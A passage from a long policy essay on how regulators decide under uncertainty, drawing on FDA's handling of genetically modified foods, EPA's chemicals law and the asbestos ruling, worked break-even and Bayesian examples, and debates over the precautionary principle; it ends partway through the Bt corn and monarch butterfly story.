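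Two of FDA's chemistry divisions reported in November 1991 that one common method of inserting genes caused side effects in up to 30 percent of plants. Breeders could remove most of these effects later, but might miss a raised level of a natural toxin unless they tested for it. Gerald Guest, who ran FDA's Center for Veterinary Medicine, favoured review before sale. He urged his colleagues to cut any suggestion that a lack of information was evidence for "no regulatory concerns".

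FDA's lawyers later replied that critics had taken these remarks out of context, that many concerned an earlier draft, and that the final statement had addressed them. Pelletier went to the National Records Center to read the documents FDA cited. He agreed that the agency had reviewed the science thoroughly, but he found nothing in the file on whether genetic engineering causes unintended changes more often than conventional breeding does, or causes different kinds.

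Pelletier is an open critic of the policy, and his extracts are a small selection from about 44,000 pages. Kahl later helped explain the policy in *FDA's Policy on Foods Derived From New Plant Varieties*, written with Maryanski and Flamm, so an objection to the draft did not necessarily mean opposition to the final text. But her complaint about missing data was a factual claim that FDA could have answered by citing a study.

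### The court's deference

The coalition that sued included scientists worried about unexpected toxins and religious leaders who believed their faith forbade modified food. By the time the court ruled, companies had put at least 36 such foods on the market. In September 2000, Judge Kollar-Kotelly decided every count of *Alliance for Bio-Integrity v. Shalala* in FDA's favour.

The coalition's best argument was that a food cannot be generally recognized as safe while experts disagree about its safety. FDA's criteria require technical evidence of safety that is usually published and that the scientific community generally accepts. A severe conflict among experts rules out general recognition. The coalition offered statements from scientists, one of whom called the technique inherently risky.

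Kollar-Kotelly refused to consider statements that had not been before FDA when it made its decision. FDA did have the staff memos, but she held that objections from lower-level officials do not invalidate an agency's policy. The coalition disputed that experts agreed on the safety of using DNA to alter organisms, though it did not dispute that DNA is safe to eat. She deferred to FDA on whether experts agreed, reasoning that courts should be especially careful not to choose between reasonable options when the science is uncertain.

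Uncertainty thus helped the product twice, first when FDA presumed it was safe and again when the court deferred to FDA. The court would probably have deferred in the same way if FDA had required a petition for every modified food, so its ruling is poor evidence that the presumption was correct. The ruling also relied partly on a doctrine that judges should accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court abandoned that doctrine in 2024, so a judge today would have to interpret the additive clause independently, while still giving weight to FDA's scientific judgement.

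The ruling also made it easier for FDA to permit foods by default than to require tests. FDA had issued its statement without inviting public comment or studying the environmental effects. Kollar-Kotelly held that FDA did not need public comment because it could still regulate any particular food, and did not need an environmental study because deciding not to regulate is not a federal action under environmental law. FDA would have needed formal rulemaking to impose a binding duty to submit tests.

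In January 2001, FDA proposed requiring companies to submit their safety information, according to the General Accounting Office's *Genetically Modified Foods* (2002). FDA's *New Plant Variety Regulatory Information* still describes the process as voluntary.

### Fourteen consultations

In *Meeting on the Safety and Labeling of Genetically Modified Organisms*, Jacobson (1999) presented FDA officials with two conflicting statements about who was responsible for the safety of biotech food. A Monsanto spokesman had said that assuring its safety was FDA's job, while FDA's 1992 statement made the producer responsible. FDA was legally right, but a company can be responsible for safety without having to prove it to anyone.

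In a consultation, a company discusses its crop with FDA and then submits a summary of its own safety assessment. FDA staff review the summary. If they have no further questions, they send a letter that says so and reminds the company that it is responsible for safety.

To find out how this worked, Gurian-Sherman, in *Holes in the Biotech Safety Net*, examined 14 of the 53 consultations that FDA completed between 1994 and 2001. He was a former EPA scientist working for the Center for Science in the Public Interest (CSPI), an advocacy group that supports genetic engineering in principle. FDA had asked for more data in six of the 14 cases, and in three of them the company did not supply it. The Center for Science in the Public Interest's *Plugging the holes in biotech food safety* names the companies as Monsanto, CIBA-Geigy and Dow AgroSciences. All three crops were insect-resistant corn:

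- Monsanto had no figures on the composition of the leaves and stalks of its MON 809 corn, which cattle eat. FDA cleared the grain but told Monsanto that it could not answer inquiries about the rest of the plant.
- CIBA-Geigy supplied protein levels and argued that any nutritional defect would have affected how the plants grew. It gave no evidence for that link. FDA's veterinary scientists wrote that they still thought more nutritional data would strengthen the assessment.
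- Dow AgroSciences declined to add minimum and maximum values to its composition tables, saying that they would not significantly improve the data.

Gurian-Sherman also found obvious errors that FDA had missed in three of the 14 submissions. In two of them, for a modified tomato and a modified cantaloupe, the developer argued that its new protein was safe because people are already exposed to it naturally through a virus found in the gut. CSPI thought the papers the developer cited did not show this.

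The FDA rejected the criticism. Laura Tarantino, a senior official, told the Washington Post that companies had provided all the data the agency considered important, and called raised levels of harmful compounds a "very hypothetical risk". Her remarks come from *FDA missed obvious errors with harmful GM compounds* (2003), the campaign group GMWatch's copy of the article. Timothy Willard, a food industry spokesman, said in the same article that no company had ever opted out of the voluntary process, and he was willing to see some form of review become mandatory.

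Reason pointed out that Monsanto never marketed MON 809 and so had no need to complete the data. It added that a phone call to the FDA or the companies would have cleared up many of the supposed lapses. Val Giddings of the Biotechnology Industry Organization asked how the gut virus could have reached the colon without passing through the rest of the digestive tract.

The three refusals are weak evidence of danger. Two concerned the value of corn plants as cattle feed and the third concerned the ranges in a table, and Gurian-Sherman himself thought that the crops on the market appeared safe. His sample was also small, and he chose it to cover a range of crops and developers. The refusals are much better evidence that FDA can do little when a company refuses a request, since it cannot compel an answer unless it decides to treat the crop as a food additive. Tarantino's assurance that FDA got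 everything important is hard to reconcile with what the agency's own veterinary scientists wrote about CIBA-Geigy's corn.

### The chemicals law that required evidence before tests

EPA faced a harder version of this problem with industrial chemicals. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 left existing chemicals on the market, about 62,000 of them by the time EPA began its reviews. To make a company test one, EPA had to find that the existing data were inadequate and that the chemical either "may present an unreasonable risk" or was produced in large quantities with substantial exposure. It then had to write a formal rule, which could take years.

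For a chemical that few people were known to encounter, EPA therefore needed some evidence of risk before it could order the tests that would show the risk. In *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1988), a federal appeals court tried to keep this threshold low, ruling that EPA needed only a "more-than-theoretical" basis for suspicion and could rely on inference. EPA still needed a clue to infer from, such as a chemical's close resemblance to a known poison, and for many chemicals it had none. GAO reported in 2005 that EPA had required tests for fewer than 200 of the 62,000.

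New chemicals were easier for EPA to stop than existing ones, but no better understood. A manufacturer had to notify EPA 90 days before starting production but did not have to run any tests first. About 15 percent of the notices included health or safety test data, according to GAO. When data were missing, EPA's scientists mostly compared the new chemical with similar ones already tested.

Asbestos, by contrast, had decades of research documenting its dangers. In 1989, after ten years of work, EPA ordered a phased ban on almost all asbestos products. Manufacturers sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos causes cancer. But the 1976 law required EPA to choose the least burdensome control that would protect people adequately, and EPA had compared its ban with doing nothing, without properly considering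 less strict controls. It had also neglected the dangers of some substitutes.

The court sharply criticized the cost, calculating that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million per life saved. It also remarked that swallowed toothpicks would kill more people than some of the bans would save. These were the worst cases; EPA had estimated that the whole rule would save 148 to 202 lives for $450 million to $800 million, or roughly $2 million to $5 million per life.

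EPA thus had to prove both that asbestos was dangerous and that no milder control would be enough. Asbestos is one of the most thoroughly studied carcinogens in the world, and if EPA could not meet this burden for asbestos, it had little reason to try for other chemicals. It did not ban another existing chemical under the same section for the next 25 years.

Congress rewrote the law in June 2016. EPA can now order tests when it needs them to evaluate a chemical, without first finding that the chemical may be risky. It must ignore cost when deciding whether a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, and it no longer has to choose the least burdensome way to regulate. Congress also reversed the default for new chemicals. A company cannot begin producing one until EPA has decided about its risk, and if EPA has too little information to judge, it must restrict the chemical until it knows more.

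Congress changed less for existing chemicals. EPA must still show an unreasonable risk before imposing a control, but it can make a company run the tests, so it no longer depends on luck or the company's goodwill for the evidence. FDA's consultations lack this combination.

EPA used its new powers in March 2024 to ban chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported, giving some chlorine plants up to 12 years to replace it. Industry groups challenged the ban. In June 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a few weeks later. The wider law is also in dispute. In September 2025 EPA proposed to judge the risk of each use of a chemical separately instead of the risk of the chemical as a whole, and in January 2026 a House committee took up a draft bill that would ease the review of new chemicals.

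### What a clean test result shows

Defenders of modified crops often point out that nobody has found any harm. Fred Gould, a member of the National Academy of Sciences panel that reported on pest-resistant crops in 2000, said on the radio that the panel had found no reason to suspect the crops were unsafe. Pelletier objects that the panel confused "no evidence of harm" with "evidence of no harm" in its report. Finding no harm is stronger evidence of safety when the search was more likely to detect a harm that existed.

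The relation is simple to calculate. The prior odds are the odds that a product is hazardous before anyone tests it, and the posterior odds are the odds after a clean result. The detection rate is the share of hazardous products that the test catches, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless products that it wrongly flags. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × (1 − detection rate) ÷ (1 − false-positive rate)

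Suppose 100 of 1,000 new products are hazardous, so the prior probability that a product is hazardous is 10 percent. A test wrongly flags 5 percent of the harmless products and catches only 20 percent of the hazardous ones. It therefore clears 855 harmless products and 80 hazardous ones. The chance that a cleared product is hazardous is 80 ÷ 935, or about 8.6 percent, only slightly below the 10 percent before the test.

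If the test catches 90 percent of hazards, it clears only 10 hazardous products along with the same 855 harmless ones. The chance that a cleared product is hazardous falls to 10 ÷ 865, or about 1.2 percent. A company could truthfully report "no evidence of harm" in both cases.

It takes about 13 clean results from the weak test to match one from the strong test, and only if each weak test has an independent chance of catching the problem. For example, 13 short feeding studies in rats would all miss an illness that takes ten years to develop.

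The starting estimate also matters. Many plant scientists would put the chance that a modified crop is hazardous far below 10 percent. If the starting estimate is 0.1 percent, the weak test lowers it to about 0.08 percent. A supporter and a critic who both accept a weak test's result will still believe almost exactly what they did before, which helps explain why the argument over modified food has lasted so long.

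Years of safe sales also count as a test. Reason argued that about 70 percent of processed foods in the United States contained ingredients from modified crops, so a major problem should already have appeared. That is strong evidence against a food making people ill within hours, but much weaker evidence against a small rise in a common disease. This is partly because FDA does not require labels on modified foods unless they differ materially from the ordinary version, a position Kollar-Kotelly upheld. Without labels, researchers can hardly compare people who eat modified corn with people who do not. *Risk Assessment of Genetically Modified Food and Neoliberalism* (Meghani, 2014) adds that nobody tracks these foods after they go on sale, so long-term effects are likely to go unrecognized.

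### Who gains by not looking

A company usually knows more about its product than anyone else and can test it most cheaply. But if products are allowed until someone shows they are harmful, the company may have good financial reasons not to test.

Suppose a product will earn $50 million and the strong test costs $2 million. If the company already has permission to sell, a clean result earns it nothing extra. The test has a 13.5 percent chance of flagging the product, counting false alarms, and the company would then have to withdraw it. The test therefore costs the company $8.75 million on average, including $6.75 million in expected lost earnings. If the company needs a clean result before it can sell, the same test is worth about $41 million to it.

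A duty to report bad news can give companies another reason not to look for it. The 1976 chemicals law required companies to tell EPA promptly if they learned that a chemical posed a substantial risk, but it did not generally require them to find out. In 2005 DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over EPA's claims that it had withheld information about PFOA, a chemical used to make Teflon, including evidence from 1981 that PFOA had passed from a pregnant worker to her fetus. A company that had never tested its workers' blood would not have had that evidence to report.

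The usual reply is that others besides regulators also punish unsafe products. Reason noted that food producers who harm their customers face civil penalties and possibly criminal charges. Pelletier, a critic of FDA's policy, agrees that fear of bad publicity and legal action normally pushes food companies to follow safety guidelines. Companies also kept consulting FDA voluntarily, which offers some support for this view.

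In the example, suppose a hazardous product would cost the company $500 million in damages if someone traced the harm to it. Testing then pays for itself if the chance of the harm being traced is above about one in five. Liability can give companies enough incentive to test when the harm is food poisoning, because victims fall ill quickly and remember what they ate. The incentive is much weaker when the harm is a cancer that appears after 20 years and has many other possible causes.

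StarLink, a genetically modified corn that EPA had approved only for animal feed, shows how traceability helps. In 2000 environmental groups paid a laboratory to test taco shells and found StarLink's DNA in them. Recalls and lawsuits followed, although nobody had shown that the corn had made anyone ill. The groups could trace the corn because it carried a distinctive gene, but *CSPI on Pew's biotech foods report*, from the Center for Science in the Public Interest, calls the discovery extremely lucky because government agencies did almost no testing of their own.

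Shifting the burden of proof to the maker is also difficult, because nobody can prove a product harmless in every respect. Reason argued that scientific inquiry has no obvious endpoint, so opponents of a product can always ask for another study. Gregory Conko of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, claimed that no conventionally bred crop could pass the tests that regulators apply to genetically modified ones. The *Hormones* ruling had held, for much the same reason, that theoretical uncertainty could not justify a ban.

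Laws that put the burden of proof on the maker rarely require proof that a product is completely harmless. The food additive clause requires reasonable certainty that an additive is safe for its intended use, and FDA approves drugs with known side effects. Companies need to know in advance which tests will be enough. FDA's guidance for modified foods listed general properties to consider but did not say how to test for them, and Gurian-Sherman wanted detailed testing standards as well as mandatory review. Such standards would also limit the endless requests for data that Reason warned of.

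## Weighing false alarms against missed hazards

Even with good testing standards, a regulator often has to decide before anyone knows whether a product is harmful. It can raise a false alarm by controlling a product that turns out to be harmless, or miss a hazard by leaving a harmful product uncontrolled because nobody has shown the harm. Demanding more evidence reduces false alarms but increases missed hazards, so how much evidence to require depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

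### The break-even probability

Let p be the probability that a product is harmful and L the size of the harm in dollars if it is, counting illness and death. Let r be the share of that harm a control would prevent, and C the cost of the control, including any benefits people lose because of it. On average, the control is worthwhile when:

p × r × L > C

Officials made much the same comparison in the 1992 White House test.

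Suppose a product might cause $10 billion in harm, and a control costing $100 million would prevent half of it. If the product is harmful, the control saves $5 billion, so it is worth imposing when the probability of harm is above 2 percent ($100 million ÷ $5 billion). A regulator that waits until harm is more likely than not will forgo a worthwhile control when the probability is between 2 and 50 percent.

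That can be expensive. Suppose ten such products each have a 10 percent chance of being harmful, and controlling all ten costs $1 billion. On average, nine are harmless, so $900 million is spent on false alarms. But controlling the tenth prevents $5 billion of harm, for a net benefit of $4 billion.

The break-even probability also equals the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of both mistakes. Here a false alarm wastes $100 million, and a missed hazard costs $4.9 billion (the $5 billion of preventable harm minus the $100 million the regulator saved by doing nothing). A threshold of 50 percent is right only when the two mistakes cost the same. They roughly do in a lawsuit over money, where a wrong verdict costs one side what the other gains, but there is no reason to expect this in regulation. If the control cost $4 billion, the break-even probability would be 80 percent, and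 "more likely than not" would be too weak a standard.

The benzene plurality avoided the worst of this problem because, although OSHA had to show that a risk more likely than not existed, that risk could be a small chance of death.

Regulators can also choose among controls. Suppose a warning label costs $5 million and prevents 5 percent of the harm, or $500 million. The label breaks even at a probability of 1 percent and remains the better choice until about 2.1 percent, when the stronger control's extra protection becomes worth its extra cost. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly suggests matching the response to the evidence. Weak evidence might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence a public warning, and still stronger evidence a binding control.

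### Probability and the quality of evidence

"Verifiable" in Marden's phrase refers to the quality of the evidence, which is separate from the probability of harm. A regulator may have excellent evidence of a tiny probability, such as decades of records showing that a pill kills one patient in ten million, or poor evidence of a large probability, such as toxicologists' guesses that average a 10 percent chance of harm from an untested solvent.

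If the regulator can never revisit its decision, only the average value of p matters. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent. The $100 million control then prevents $500 million of harm on average, the same as if everyone agreed that p was 10 percent. Poor evidence is a good reason to look for better evidence, but not to treat that 10 percent as zero, as a regulator does when it ignores every unverified risk.

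The quality of the evidence still matters, because anyone can claim that a product has a 10 percent chance of being harmful. Suppose campaigners claim this about 1,000 products, only one of which is harmful. Controlling all of them would cost $100 billion and prevent $5 billion of harm. Regulators therefore need to screen out weak claims, though they can require much less than proof of harm.

Another argument for demanding solid evidence is that regulators may otherwise be too cautious. In the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Science versus Presumption in Assessing Risk*, Henry Miller and Gregory Conko argue that the public and Congress blame officials for missed hazards but seldom notice false alarms. They quote Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who testified in 1974 that the FDA could find no case of a congressional committee investigating its failure to approve a drug, but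 that hearings criticizing approvals had been too frequent to count. Patients injured by a drug can testify against it, but those who would have benefited from a rejected drug usually never find out.

This bias is plausible at an agency that approves each product, because its officials will have approved any product that later causes harm. It is less plausible for existing chemicals under the 1976 law, because EPA had not approved them and manufacturers had the money and the motive to fight controls, as they did over asbestos.

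### The case for learning first

The best argument for waiting is that the regulator can learn which products are harmful and control only those. Suppose p is 10 percent and the regulator will know in a year whether the product is harmful. Acting now costs $100 million whether or not it is. If the regulator waits, it has only a 10 percent chance of having to pay the $100 million, so the expected cost is $10 million.

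Waiting also lets through the harm that the control would have prevented during the year. The control prevents $500 million of harm on average, so if a share s of the harm falls within the year:

cost of waiting = $10 million + $500 million × s

Waiting costs less than acting if this total is below $100 million, which happens when s is below 18 percent. If 5 percent of the harm falls within the year, waiting costs $35 million, which is $65 million less than acting. If 30 percent does, waiting costs $160 million and the regulator should act now.

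Waiting is most attractive for risks near the break-even point. At a probability of 2 percent, waiting is better if less than 98 percent of the harm falls within the year. At 50 percent, that share must be below 2 percent.

Miller and Conko endorse a broader version of this argument from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. He wanted society to learn about risks by trial and error, restrict products only on genuine evidence of potential harm, and use the wealth from innovation to cope with mistakes. Poorer societies have higher death rates, so on this view expensive controls can cause deaths. Miller and Conko cite an estimate of one extra death for every $7.25 million of regulatory costs.

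On that figure, the $100 million control causes about 14 deaths. Valuing each death at $10 million adds $138 million to the control's cost and raises the break-even probability from 2 percent to about 4.8 percent. This probably overstates the effect, because it partly counts the same loss twice, but even 4.8 percent is far below 50 percent.

The 18 percent figure assumes that the year settles the question, that a late control works as well as an early one, and that the regulator acts as soon as it has the answer. EPA took ten years to write its asbestos rule, and the harm during such a delay counts towards s.

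A temporary control can be better than either waiting or imposing a permanent one. Suppose the control costs $10 million a year for ten years instead of $100 million at the start. The regulator can impose it now and lift it after a year if the product proves harmless. This costs $19 million on average, which is $10 million for the first year plus a 10 percent chance of paying the other $90 million. Waiting costs $9 million plus $500 million × s, so waiting is now better only if less than 2 percent of the harm falls within the year.

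That is a good argument for provisional measures like those in Article 5.7 of the WTO agreement, as long as someone does the research while they are in force. A complete ban can make the research harder, because nobody can study how a product affects its users if nobody is using it.

### When waiting does not work

An irreversible harm can become unavoidable long before anyone observes it. Suppose a company releases an engineered microbe that spreads through the soil and damages crops over 20 years. Little of the damage appears in the first year, but if nobody can recall the microbe, nearly all of the damage is already unavoidable. In the calculation, s must therefore be the share of the harm that becomes unavoidable during the year. If that share is close to 100 percent, waiting costs about $510 million, five times as much as acting now. False alarms can also cause irreversible harm, since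 a patient may die waiting for a drug that is later approved.

Waiting is also a mistake if it produces no evidence. If there is only a one-in-four chance that the year will settle the question, waiting is better only when s is below 4.5 percent. A lack of evidence is a practical worry wherever companies gain by not testing. In *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, the philosophers Carter and Peterson describe the core idea of precaution as the view that preventive action is sometimes better than waiting for more information. On these figures, it is better whenever the information is unlikely to come or likely to come too late.

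Under deep uncertainty, experts do not agree on a value of p to put into the formula. The break-even probability can still help sometimes. If experts' estimates range from 5 to 40 percent, all of them exceed the 2 percent break-even point, so the experts can agree on the control without agreeing on the risk. If the estimates range from 0.01 to 20 percent, or the experts refuse to give any, the regulator needs another way to choose.

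### Expected value and maximin

The break-even formula applies expected value. A regulator multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each option and picks the option with the best total. This puts false alarms and missed hazards on the same scale. Sunstein's later article, *The Precautionary Principle as a Basis for Decision Making* (2005), similarly recommends balancing costs against benefits.

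Expected-value calculations require probabilities and ignore people's dislike of large losses. Sunstein gives the example of a choice between losing $20 for certain and a 1 percent chance of losing $1,980. The gamble costs only $19.80 on average, but most people would gladly pay the $20 to avoid it. A government with the same preference would impose the $100 million control at a probability somewhat below 2 percent.

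Under maximin, a regulator ignores probabilities and picks the option with the least bad worst outcome. Without the control, the worst outcome is $10 billion of harm. With it, the worst outcome is $5.1 billion, which is the harm the control fails to prevent plus the cost of the control. Maximin therefore favours the control, but would still favour it if the control cost $4.9 billion and the chance of harm were one in a billion.

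A related rule, minimax regret, minimizes the largest possible gap between the actual outcome and the best available one. Suppose the control cost $3 billion. Maximin would still favour it, since the worst outcome would be a loss of $8 billion with the control and $10 billion without it. But the regulator would regret spending $3 billion on a harmless product more than losing $2 billion by leaving a harmful one alone, so minimax regret favours doing nothing. The philosopher Daniel Steel points out in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* that different scholars have used each rule to interpret the precautionary principle, which cannot be equivalent to both.

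Stephen Gardiner, another philosopher, limits maximin to cases where nobody knows anything about the probabilities, the precaution is sure to prevent catastrophe, it costs very little, and every alternative might end in catastrophe. These conditions keep maximin from requiring absurdly expensive precautions. Steel objects that many other decision rules also favour precaution in such easy cases, so Gardiner's version gives little guidance about harder ones. The $100 million control, for example, doesn't qualify because it prevents only half the harm.

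### The argument from ruin

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that the possibility of ruin justifies precaution even without evidence that ruin will happen. Ruin is a loss from which a system cannot recover, such as the extinction of a species. They measure harm by how much is destroyed and for how long, so they treat permanent harm as infinite and conclude that even a tiny probability of it outweighs any finite benefit. They would require whoever proposes an action that risks ruin to show with near-certainty that it is safe.

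They also argue that small risks of ruin accumulate. If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin, the chance after n exposures is 1 − 0.9999ⁿ, which is 63 percent after 10,000 exposures and more than 99 percent after 50,000. Past survival is weak evidence of safety, and a regulator that waits for ruin before acting will, by definition, act too late.

Someone must still show that the harm could spread through the whole system. Taleb and colleagues think scientists can do this by studying how the system's parts are connected, without calculating a probability. They would leave small-scale nuclear power to ordinary cost-benefit analysis because the damage from an accident is local. They would severely restrict genetically modified crops because the crops can crossbreed with wild plants and farmers grow them over huge areas.

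Treating ruin as infinitely bad gives regulators no way to choose between two options that both risk it. If banning modified crops also had a tiny chance of destroying civilization, perhaps through famine and war, banning and allowing them would both have infinite expected harm. Taleb and colleagues reject the famine argument, comparing it to urging people to play Russian roulette to escape poverty. They also say that some risks are practically zero, because life has survived trillions of small natural variations. But if regulators may round some probabilities down to zero, supporters of modified crops can ask them to do the same for the risk from those crops, and the dispute is again about how likely the harm is.

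Great caution can be justified even if the harm from extinction is treated as finite. If analysts count only the 8 billion people now alive and value each life at $10 million, extinction would cost $80 quadrillion. A $100 million control that halved the chance of extinction would then break even if that chance were 1 in 400 million. The cost of the control still matters because the harm is finite. A $100 billion control that was equally effective would break even at 1 in 400,000.

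The accumulation argument also holds only if people keep taking the risk and the risk does not shrink quickly. If the first exposure carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later exposure carried half the chance of the one before, the total chance of ruin would never exceed 2 in 10,000.

It is doubtful that modified crops threaten ruin at all. The risk consultant David Ropeik, quoted in the Genetic Literacy Project's *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*, calls the case that they do largely speculation and says that none of the supporting studies points to ruin.

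Taleb and colleagues contrast genetic engineering with traditional breeding, in which harmful variations die out locally before they spread. But since the 1950s, breeders have used radiation and chemicals to cause random mutations. Miller and Conko count about 2,250 of these varieties, which companies could sell without formal review. Regulators banned several, including a potato and a celery, that turned out to contain dangerous levels of toxins. Those harms were local and correctable. Taleb and colleagues could reply that a record without ruin proves little about the next variety, but that argument applies to irradiated crops as much as to genetically modified ones.

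Taleb and colleagues argue that doubts about the science call for more caution when the worst outcomes are extreme, though people often treat such doubts as a reason to delay. The argument is also useful for risks that don't threaten ruin. Suppose the harm in the earlier example is equally likely to be $1 billion or $100 billion, instead of a known $10 billion. The average is then $50.5 billion, and the break-even probability falls from 2 percent to about 0.4 percent. LSE's *Risky Business* similarly argues that greater uncertainty increases the scope for harm.

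### When precaution is risky too

Sunstein objects that strong precaution gives no guidance. He defines it as regulating any possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. Lengthy drug trials protect some patients from unsafe drugs but deprive others of good ones. A ban on nuclear power may lead a country to burn more coal. A rule that forbids a product on speculative evidence would therefore often have to forbid banning it too.

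In 2001 the US government was debating whether to cut the limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 parts per billion to 10. By Sunstein's figures, the stricter limit would cost more than $200 million a year and might save as few as five lives a year or more than 100. The head of the EPA worried that the expense would force some water companies to close, leaving people to drink from private wells that were even more contaminated. She could not use the precautionary principle to decide which limit was safer, because either one might harm people's health.

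Sunstein thinks the precautionary principle seems helpful only because people look at one risk at a time. They feel losses more keenly than gains, fear unfamiliar dangers more than familiar ones, and tend to assume that nature is benign. Taleb and colleagues reply that he fails to distinguish local harms from ruin, and that they trust nature because it has survived for so long, not because they think it is benign. Their reply answers many of his everyday examples, but not a case in which both options might lead to ruin.

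Sunstein accepts weak precaution, the principle that regulators need not wait for certainty before acting. He calls it a truism, but a useful one. In a 1998 survey, nearly one-fifth of Americans rejected this principle, agreeing that the country should take no costly steps on global warming until it was sure the problem was real.

Critics therefore argue that the principle is trivial in its weak form and self-defeating in its strong form. Steel rejects several common replies. One is to require a minimum of evidence before the principle applies, but this fails if the evidence for the precaution's side effects meets the same minimum. Another is that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Steel points out that a government also acts when it issues a regulation, so this reply would count against the regulation.

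His own reply is a consistency test. A precautionary rule must specify how serious the harm has to be, how much evidence is enough and what precaution follows. The regulator then applies the same rule to the precaution itself, and if several precautions pass, it prefers the cheapest.

Suppose a rule restricts any activity, including a precaution, that could cause a catastrophe through a scientifically plausible mechanism. *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes how Steel applies this kind of rule to climate change. He considers climate change catastrophic because many millions of people could suffer severely, but he does not consider a carbon tax catastrophic because its estimated cost is only 1 to 3.5 percent of world output by 2050. The rule therefore supports the tax without also forbidding it. If a ban on nuclear power meant burning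 much more coal, however, the rule would count against the ban, and the regulator would have to find another precaution.

Steel also argues that weak precaution is not trivial, because it excludes decision rules that let scientific uncertainty block action indefinitely. A rule that permits controls only on verifiable risks is very likely one of these.

The consistency test answers Sunstein's charge of incoherence, but the reviewer complains that its key terms are vague. Steel treats damage as irreversible if recovery takes a long time, without saying how long, and he offers no clear way to compare a health catastrophe with an economic one. This is a serious gap because the test's result depends on which harms count as catastrophic. Approving a drug too quickly or too slowly may kill some patients without causing what most people would call a catastrophe. The regulator would then still have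 to weigh costs and benefits.

### Who decides how much evidence is enough

How bad each mistake is is partly a moral question, since someone has to decide how much a death or a lost product matters. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that scientists make similar judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist has to decide when it is strong enough. In a passage that *Inductive Risk* quotes, Rudner wrote that this depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake". He would want stronger evidence that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxin than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argued in 2009 that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and set burdens of proof accordingly.

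Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 products, 100 of which are hazardous. With a strict cut-off, it flags 1 percent of the harmless products and half of the hazardous ones, for 9 false alarms and 50 missed hazards. With a looser cut-off, it flags 10 percent of the harmless products and 90 percent of the hazardous ones, for 90 false alarms and 10 missed hazards. The looser cut-off adds 81 false alarms and avoids 40 missed hazards, so it is better if a missed hazard is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm. Toxicologists can measure how many mistakes each cut-off produces, but they can't determine by experiment how bad each mistake is.

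Jeffrey (1956) replied that scientists assign probabilities to hypotheses rather than accepting or rejecting them, and that other people decide what to do. On his view, a toxicologist would report a 10 percent chance of harm, and the regulator would compare that with its 2 percent threshold.

This division of labour would address another worry in the review of Steel's book, that the same possible harm may be counted two or three times if scientists interpret the evidence cautiously and regulators then apply a precautionary rule to their report. But scientists have to make judgements before they can report any probability. To estimate a cancer risk from low doses of a chemical, for instance, they may have to extrapolate from high doses. EPA usually assumed that the risk falls in proportion to the dose and never reaches zero. Sunstein cites evidence that some toxic substances are beneficial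 at low doses. If so, that assumption would greatly overstate their danger.

Even if Jeffrey is right about scientists, the regulator still has to choose a threshold for acting. Both Stevens and the EU courts treated that as largely a policy choice. An agency that acts only when harm is more likely than not has in effect decided that a false alarm is as bad as a missed hazard, and it cannot justify that decision by citing a study.

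## What happened when hazards were poorly understood

The damage from a high evidence threshold depends on how many uncontrolled products turn out to be harmful. Americans have eaten genetically modified foods since the mid-1990s, so there are about three decades of evidence on whether they are harmful.

### The health record of modified crops

The largest review of that evidence is the National Academies' *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2016). Fred Gould, who had served on the 2000 panel, chaired the committee of 20 scientists. According to Food Tank's *Controversial GMO Study Finds No Adverse Effects on Human Health* (2016), the committee drew on more than 900 publications, 80 speakers and over 700 public comments. It found no substantiated evidence that the modified crops on the market were riskier to human health than conventionally bred ones.

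The committee examined animal studies and allergy tests. According to Agri-Pulse's *NAS study backs safety of GMO foods* (2016), the committee also compared health data from North America, where people had eaten genetically modified food for 20 years, with data from Europe, where they mostly had not. Like years of safe sales, that comparison could reveal a large effect but not a small one. The committee acknowledged that subtle or long-term effects are hard to detect.

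The campaign group Food & Water Watch accused the Academy of taking money from biotechnology firms and choosing sympathetic scientists. HealthDay's *Genetically Modified Crops Are Safe, Analysis Finds* (2016) lists the funders as three charitable funds, the Department of Agriculture and the Academy.

European regulators still review each modified crop separately, and their newer assessments reach similar conclusions. In *Assessment of genetically modified maize DP202216 × NK603 × DAS‐40278‐9*, which covers a 2022 application, the European Food Safety Authority's expert panel found no sign that the maize was toxic or likely to cause allergies. The panel relies heavily on companies' own studies, but it can demand more data before giving an opinion, which FDA cannot do in its voluntary consultations.

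This record supports the presumption of safety that FDA adopted in 1992, at least for the crops sold so far. Most of these crops resist insects, tolerate weedkillers, or both, and companies tested them even where no law required it. The record therefore provides little evidence about untested foods or very different traits. The 2016 committee wanted safety tests for any new variety, however bred, with novel traits that might be hazardous, rather than waiting for evidence of harm.

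### The monarch butterfly

The best-known environmental scare about modified crops concerned corn with a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt). The gene makes the corn produce a toxin that kills the European corn borer, a caterpillar that tunnels into the stalks. EPA first registered Bt corn in 1995. Its officials knew the toxin kills many butterfly and moth caterpillars but did not require tests on monarchs because they thought monarchs were unlikely to be in cornfields. The Pew Initiative on Food and Biotechnology's *Three Years Later* recounts that they also expected Bt corn to make up about 5 percent of field corn by 2000, but it made up 25 percent.

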